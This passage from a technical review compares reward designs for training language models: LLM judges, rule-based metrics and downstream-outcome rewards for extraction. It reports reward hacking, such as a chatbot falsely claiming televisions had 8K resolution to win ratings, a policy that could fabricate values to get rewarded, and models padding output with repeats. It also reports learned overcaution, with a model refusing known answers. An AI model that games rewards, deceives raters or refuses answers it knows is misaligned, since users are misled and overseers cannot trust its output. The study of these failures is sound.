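What the policies learned from verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to new questions. One artificial grader always rewarded the same arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it rewarded 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, because the policies had memorised which ones earned a reward. On new questions, it rewarded 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, no more than expected by chance.

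Training on correct verdicts did little better. As a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled the untrained model 32 times per question and had it abstain on the questions where its answers agreed least, matching the trained model's abstention rate. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with a judge that saw the reference answers scored 1.0 above it, differences small enough to be due to chance. The graders' knowledge corrected about one in a hundred answers to new questions. A model can't work out one country's capital from a verdict on its answer about another country, so on a new question it can rely only on its own knowledge and confidence.

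The judge's mistaken rejections did carry over to the trained model when they affected a whole kind of question. At its ordinary threshold, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that policies never learned to abstain. The researchers made it stricter, until it accepted only 35% of answers. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama gave about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so training hadn't erased the answers.

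To check whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient judge's rejections, changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers, and trained Llama three times with each version.

| | All 12 accepted | All 12 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known former-state capitals refused | 5% | 90% |
| All new questions refused | 8% | 6% |
| Average reward under the answer key | 74.1 | 71.4 |

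A developer who monitored only the averages would see a slightly lower score and slightly fewer refusals, and could easily miss that the model had dropped a whole category. In a stricter version of the experiment, rejecting just 4 of the 12 raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

The policy's refusals also depended more on the topic than the judge's rejections did, almost to the point of following a fixed rule. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. The policy trained on it refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% of the time on present-day countries.

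A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies trained on it refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they could name. Training with Sonnet, a more knowledgeable grader, did help, and those policies refused none.

Yue and Vance put several kinds of grader error on one scale, by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

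| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarded an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that only one judge accepts | 9% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Rewarded long answers | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to particular types of question | 77% to 87% |

The policy generalised most from patterns visible in the question or in the form of its own answer. The evidence is strong within the study, since the researchers changed the verdicts themselves and repeated the runs. But it covers only short questions answered from memory by fairly small models trained under a strong KL penalty. The two lost categories, one of which was naming the country a place is in, also came from the same dataset.

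### What might carry over in extraction

No one has repeated this experiment on extraction, so what follows is an inference. Each field is a kind of question that the policy can recognise in every document, so if a judge penalises wrong event counts much more heavily than wrong publication years, the policy could learn to take more care over event counts in general. It could also learn to leave doubtful values blank in one field but report them in another. But a rule-based metric with field weights can produce the same behaviour without a learned judge.

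A judge was supposed to improve on rule-based metrics by separating harmful errors from harmless ones of the same kind, which requires knowledge of the downstream analysis and the other trials. A policy that sees only the trial report can't tell which misreadings of a new report would be harmful, and it may learn only which values to give for the training documents. Adding the analysis and the other trials to its prompt would give it the information to make this distinction, but it is unknown whether the policy would learn to use it.

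Extraction is more promising than the question-answering task in one respect, because the answer is in the document. From a verdict that the count should be 12, the policy could learn to read the right row of a table, and that skill might well carry over to other reports. Reading tables correctly would prevent both harmful and harmless errors, so a judge that distinguishes between them may add little to a rule-based metric with accurate references.

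The lost capitals suggest a risk in giving credit for blanks. Suppose 3% of all fields are event counts that must be calculated from a percentage, and a strict judge rejects most of these even when they are right. If blanks earn some credit, the policy could learn to leave such fields empty. If its accuracy on them fell from 95% to 10%, overall accuracy would drop by only about 2.6 percentage points, but a meta-analysis could lose every trial that reports its results this way. Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections of correct answers by kind before training, and the policy's refusals by kind afterwards. For extraction, that means grouping the counts by field and by how the document presents the value, because grouping by field alone would not reveal this failure.

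## Rewarding the downstream result instead

A judge has to estimate how much an error matters. When the later analysis is a program, developers can instead measure the error's effect by running the analysis on the extracted data, then reward the policy based on the result. The reward then also depends on the other trials and the panel's decision rule, which a judge that reads a single trial report does not have access to.

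### Recomputing the result for each output

For the clinical trial, one training step would work like this:

1. Sample a group of extractions from the trial report.
2. Put each extraction into the meta-analysis in turn, with verified data for all the other trials.
3. Recompute the pooled risk ratio, its interval and the panel's decision.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the decision matches the one from fully verified data, and 0 if not.
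5. Turn the rewards into advantages and update the policy as usual.

The table shows a group of four outputs in two reviews. The first review contains only this trial, and the second pools it with the larger trial from the earlier example.

| Extracted events (treatment, control) | Trial alone: reward | Trial alone: advantage | Pooled risk ratio | Pooled: reward | Pooled: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
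| 12, 24 (correct) | 1 | +1 | 0.589 | 1 | 0 |
| 13, 24 | 0 | −1 | 0.594 | 1 | 0 |
| 12, 25 | 1 | +1 | 0.587 | 1 | 0 |
| 24, 12 (arms swapped) | 0 | −1 | 0.675 | 1 | 0 |

In the first review, the reward distinguishes misreading 12 as 13 from misreading 24 as 25, which field weights and severity grades could not do. In the second, even an output that swaps the arms leaves the upper limit at 0.82, so the panel still recommends the treatment. All four outputs therefore earn the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from them.

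A graded reward would avoid the tie. If the reward falls as the pooled log risk ratio gets further from the correct one, the advantages become +0.64, +0.52, +0.57 and −1.73, and training discourages the swap. But if no output in the group swaps the arms, the other three get +1.29, −1.14 and −0.15, so GRPO heavily penalizes a change in the third decimal place.

### Knowledge graphs rewarded by later use

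The most detailed test of this idea on an extraction task comes from Tsang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGraph-R1*. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to turn passages into a knowledge graph, a set of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object. A fixed system then used the graph to answer questions. The reward depended on how it did so:

- If the answering model read the facts themselves, a language-model judge decided whether the right answer followed from the retrieved facts. The reward was 1 for yes and 0 for no.
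- If the graph served as an index to the original passages, the reward was the share of relevant passages that the system found.

Both rewards measure usefulness one step before the final answer. The team also tried rewarding the final answer directly, based on its word overlap (F1) with the correct answer. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer F1 on five sets of questions.

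| How the later system uses the graph | Untrained | Rewarded for answer F1 | Rewarded for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads facts about the entities in the question | 34.9 | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| Reads the facts most similar to the question | 38.0 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| Follows paths through the graph | 38.3 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| Finds passages (HippoRAG) | 47.5 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| Finds passages (HippoRAG 2) | 48.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 |

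The usefulness rewards helped every time, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Rewarding the final answer made three of the five results worse than no training. Tsang and colleagues attribute the harm to noise, because small changes in how the answering model phrases its reply can swing the F1 score. *REMem* (2026), a study of memory in language models, gives some support for this. On 100 answers, F1 correlated with human marking at 0.55, compared with 0.83 for a language-model judge. Differences in phrasing don't affect the result of a meta-analysis, because it is a number.

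In one case study, the untrained model's graph lacked the dates needed to answer which of two film directors died first. Rewarding the downstream result taught the model to extract such dates, though nobody had given them a higher weight.

### Memory extraction

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to add, update and delete facts extracted from long conversations and stored for later questions. The model earned a reward of 1 if a fixed answering model then gave exactly the right answer, and 0 otherwise. In one conversation, a man adopted a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained model deleted the fact about Buddy, apparently taking the second adoption as a correction of the first, while the trained model kept both dogs.

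The training set had only 152 questions. When the answering model was also trained, the system trained with GRPO scored 62.7 out of 100 under a language-model judge. A version trained to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 58.8, and one trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning method, scored 57.5. Outcome training therefore beat imitation with GRPO but not with PPO.

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used more frequent rewards. After each conversation, a language model answered five prepared questions from the stored facts, and a judge marked the answers. Most of the improvement on the LoCoMo benchmark came from imitating a stronger model, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.1% before training to 81.7%. Outcome training then raised it to 84.2%.

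*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for the F1 score of later answers, and F1 on LoCoMo rose from 30.6 to 49.7. The same kind of reward had failed for knowledge graphs. It may have worked here because *Memory-R2* used a much stronger answering model, with 120 billion parameters, and averaged the reward over many questions.

None of these four teams compared its outcome reward with a reward for matching a reference extraction, or with a judge that scored the extraction without running the later task. *Memory-R1* compared exact match with a judge, but only as rewards for training the answering model. Training with the judge reward led to longer answers, a higher judge score (63.6 against 57.5) and a lower F1 (33.7 against 41.1). *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) also scores extraction by success on the later task, citing the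 variance and bias of judges, but it uses the scores to improve the prompt without changing the model's weights.

### Judging after seeing the consequences

Developers can also keep the judge and show it the result before it scores. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbots appeared earlier, call this hindsight feedback. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out. The advice itself can influence that prediction, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic. In their theory, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating if the rater instead sees an outcome simulated separately from the chatbot's claims. This holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulation's errors.

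The simulated customer produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of feedback. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the purchases got worse. The chatbot learned, for instance, to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution.

The study with 200 people measured the quality of their purchases as well as their ratings. A purchase that did not meet the buyer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The average was −0.16 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 for the one trained with hindsight. In the first group, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% in the second.

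This is the best-controlled evidence that a judge trains a model better when it sees outcomes, since the two chatbots differed only in the feedback they received. But people tested only the finished chatbots, and the benefit may be smaller in extraction, where a model has less room to mislead its rater. A program could give an extraction judge the same hindsight by showing it the recomputed risk ratio beside the correct one.

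### The case for outcome rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the general case for basing rewards on measured consequences. Most rewards for language models come from what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action without seeing what it leads to. The model then cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake gives better feedback than an expert who has only read the recipe.

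Extraction fits this argument well in one respect, because rerunning the analysis shows how much a misreading matters. Scoring by annotators, rubrics or judges depends on predicting this, and those predictions are poor, as the earlier sections showed. Rerunning the analysis also accounts for offsetting errors and unusual decision rules without anyone having to list them. Unlike a learned judge, the program can't be persuaded to give a higher score.

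Outcome rewards have less of an advantage when the target result comes from verified data, as in the worked example, because a developer with verified values could simply reward exact matches. They add most when developers know the right result but not the right value of every field. This was the case in the memory studies, where the training data had answers to questions but no list of the facts the model should have stored. A trusted published meta-analysis could also supply the target result, though the earlier evidence on errors in published reviews is a reason for caution.

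As with a judge, what the policy learns from an outcome reward and applies to new documents may be mostly skill at reading tables.

### When every output gets the same reward

Ties like the one in the pooled review could be very common. Suppose 17% of extractions contain an error and 6.6% of those errors change the statistical significance of the result. These are the rates that Xu and colleagues found for trials and for meta-analyses with errors, so combining them probably overstates how often a single extraction matters. About 1.1% of outputs would then change the conclusion. If outputs were independent, the chance that none in a group of eight did so would be

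(1 − 0.011)⁸ ≈ 0.91

so nine groups in ten would teach the policy nothing. With 64 outputs per group, about half would.

Developers could train mainly on reviews where one trial can change the result, such as those with few trials or an interval that ends close to 1. They could also test each extraction with several questions, as Shen and colleagues did with five per conversation. When Shen's team gave rewards for only one conversation in eight, accuracy fell to 80.9%, slightly below that of the model trained only by imitation.

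### Deciding which field deserves the credit

A wrong decision doesn't show which field caused it. If a model extracts nine fields correctly but reads 12 as 13 in the tenth, and that error makes the decision wrong, GRPO discourages all ten. Several memory studies add separate rewards for this reason. *MemPO* (2026), for example, argues that rewarding only the final task can leave the stored information poor, and assigns credit to the memory separately.

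Shen and colleagues sort stored facts into four types, three of which are searchable. They count which searchable type the answering model retrieves most often and multiply the training updates for that type by four. In a smaller training run, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.0%, and larger multipliers did worse. An extraction developer could similarly record which fields the analysis uses and weight them accordingly. Event counts would get a large weight, and publication year would get none unless the reviewers select trials by date. But this only produces field weights, which have the same limits as they did under rule-based rewards.

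A program could also trace a wrong decision to individual fields by starting from the verified record and inserting the model's values one at a time. Suppose the model reads 12 as 13 and the control count of 24 as 25. Only the 13 changes the panel's decision when inserted alone, so the program attributes the wrong decision to the first field. The opposite procedure, which starts from the model's record and corrects one value at a time, can make an error look valuable. Here the two errors offset each other, so the panel starts with the right decision, and correcting the control count from 25 to 24 makes it wrong. The literature reviewed here contains no published test of either procedure on extraction.

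Credit is also hard to assign between documents. If each output covers every trial in a review, an early mistake can change how later extractions affect the result. *Memory-R2* addresses the same problem in successive conversations, where each output soon has a different set of stored facts. It saves the stored facts at one point, reruns only the next conversation several times, and compares those reruns with each other. Adding this to ordinary GRPO raised F1 from 46.6 to 49.7 and reduced the share of necessary evidence missing from memory from 10.2% to 6.7%. In a meta-analysis, keeping verified data for the other trials, as in step 2 above, also ensures that extractions are compared under the same conditions.

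### Late results and other uses

Recomputing a risk ratio takes a fraction of a second, but the ratio is still some way from the consequences that Silver and Sutton have in mind. It takes years to find out whether patients do better under the panel's guideline, and the answer depends on much besides the extraction. Silver and Sutton acknowledge such delays and give drug trials as an example. Simulating the outcomes avoids the wait but requires trusting the simulation.

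A model trained for one use may also perform poorly in another. In *AutoGraph-R1*, the two rewards led the 7-billion-parameter model to make different errors. On one dataset, the reward for graphs that contain the answer raised recall from 93.7% to 96.7% and lowered precision from 98.5% to 97.5%. On another dataset, the reward for finding passages raised precision from 96.8% to 99.5% and lowered recall from 95.3% to 93.1%. When the researchers put their trained model into the original HippoRAG software, which they had not used in training, average F1 rose only from 32.1 to 32.5.

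Changing the answering model did less harm. Shen and colleagues found that, using facts extracted by their trained model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 84.2% accuracy and GPT-4.1 reached 81.5%. But both models answered the same kind of question. A reward based on the panel's decision would not penalize the misreading of 12 as 2, though that error matters to an economist. Developers who expect several uses could run several analyses and average the rewards, weighted by how likely each use is.

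### Extracting the answer instead of the data

The policy may learn to write whatever values produce the expected result. Suppose it is rewarded when the panel makes the right decision from a single trial, and 80% of the training trials show a significant benefit. A policy that always recorded one event under treatment would usually make the drug look effective, and would earn an average reward close to 0.8 without reading the treatment count. When the policy can't find the count in a report, a very low guess would give it the best chance of being rewarded.

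A policy that sees the question in advance can earn reward even more easily, by guessing the answer. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) trains a model to take notes while reading a long text, and rewards each step by how many more of the right answer's words the notes contain afterwards. A correct guess earns the same as a fact from the text, so this part of the reward doesn't require the notes to be faithful.

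It is unclear how often policies do this. Tsang and colleagues used a language model to check their graphs against the source passages and found that accuracy improved on all four datasets under both rewards. Their policy saw only the passages and not the question, which makes feeding answers much harder. Their Llama models did take a different shortcut, repeating the same facts until they ran out of space. The team had to subtract a penalty for repetition and give zero reward to any graph in which more than 30% of the facts were repeats.

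### Combining rules, judges and outcomes

These difficulties suggest dividing the work. For extraction, a mixed design could have three parts:

- Rules check every output for a valid format, and check that each value appears at the place in the document that the model cites. This would stop most invented counts, but swapped arms would pass.
- A judge checks whether each value means what the field asks for, such as whether 482 is the number of patients with heart failure or the number who stopped treatment.
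- For a sample of documents with verified data, a program inserts the model's errors into the analysis and measures how often they change the result. Developers use these measurements to adjust the field weights and the judge's scores.

For the third part, suppose the judge calls 100 sampled errors serious and another 100 minor, and reruns show that 30 of the serious ones and 10 of the minor ones change a conclusion. If every changed conclusion does equal harm, the penalty for a serious error should be three times that for a minor one. If the judge's penalty were ten times as large, it would need rescaling. The reruns could also reveal a bad rule, for instance if outputs that pass the citation check still change many results.

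Researchers have tested pieces of this on memory extraction. Shen and colleagues multiply the outcome reward by a validity gate and a length penalty:

reward = valid × accuracy × (1 − 0.8 × excess length)

A valid output that supports four of five answers and has an excess length of 0.25 earns 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. *Memory-R2* tested different strengths of a similar length penalty and got the best answers with a moderate one, presumably because outputs keep clutter without a penalty and lose useful facts under a strong one. *MemReader* (2026) combines format rules and a length limit with a judge that scores correctness, completeness and unsupported content. Its judge compares the output with a reference and does not run a later task.

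*All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains its judge on rule-based scores. A program scores each step by how much of the necessary evidence it adds, and a reward model learns from those scores before it grades the policy's steps. The evidence for using outcomes to correct a judge is less direct. Silver and Sutton propose a similar method, in which user feedback gradually adjusts how the reward combines measured signals, but they report no experiment. The hindsight study tested a simpler version by showing the outcome to the judge.

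Nobody appears to have trained an extraction model with all three parts. A developer who tried would need two sets of verified documents, one to adjust the judge and one to test the policy. With a single set, the test would miss any harmful error the adjusted judge had learned to overlook.
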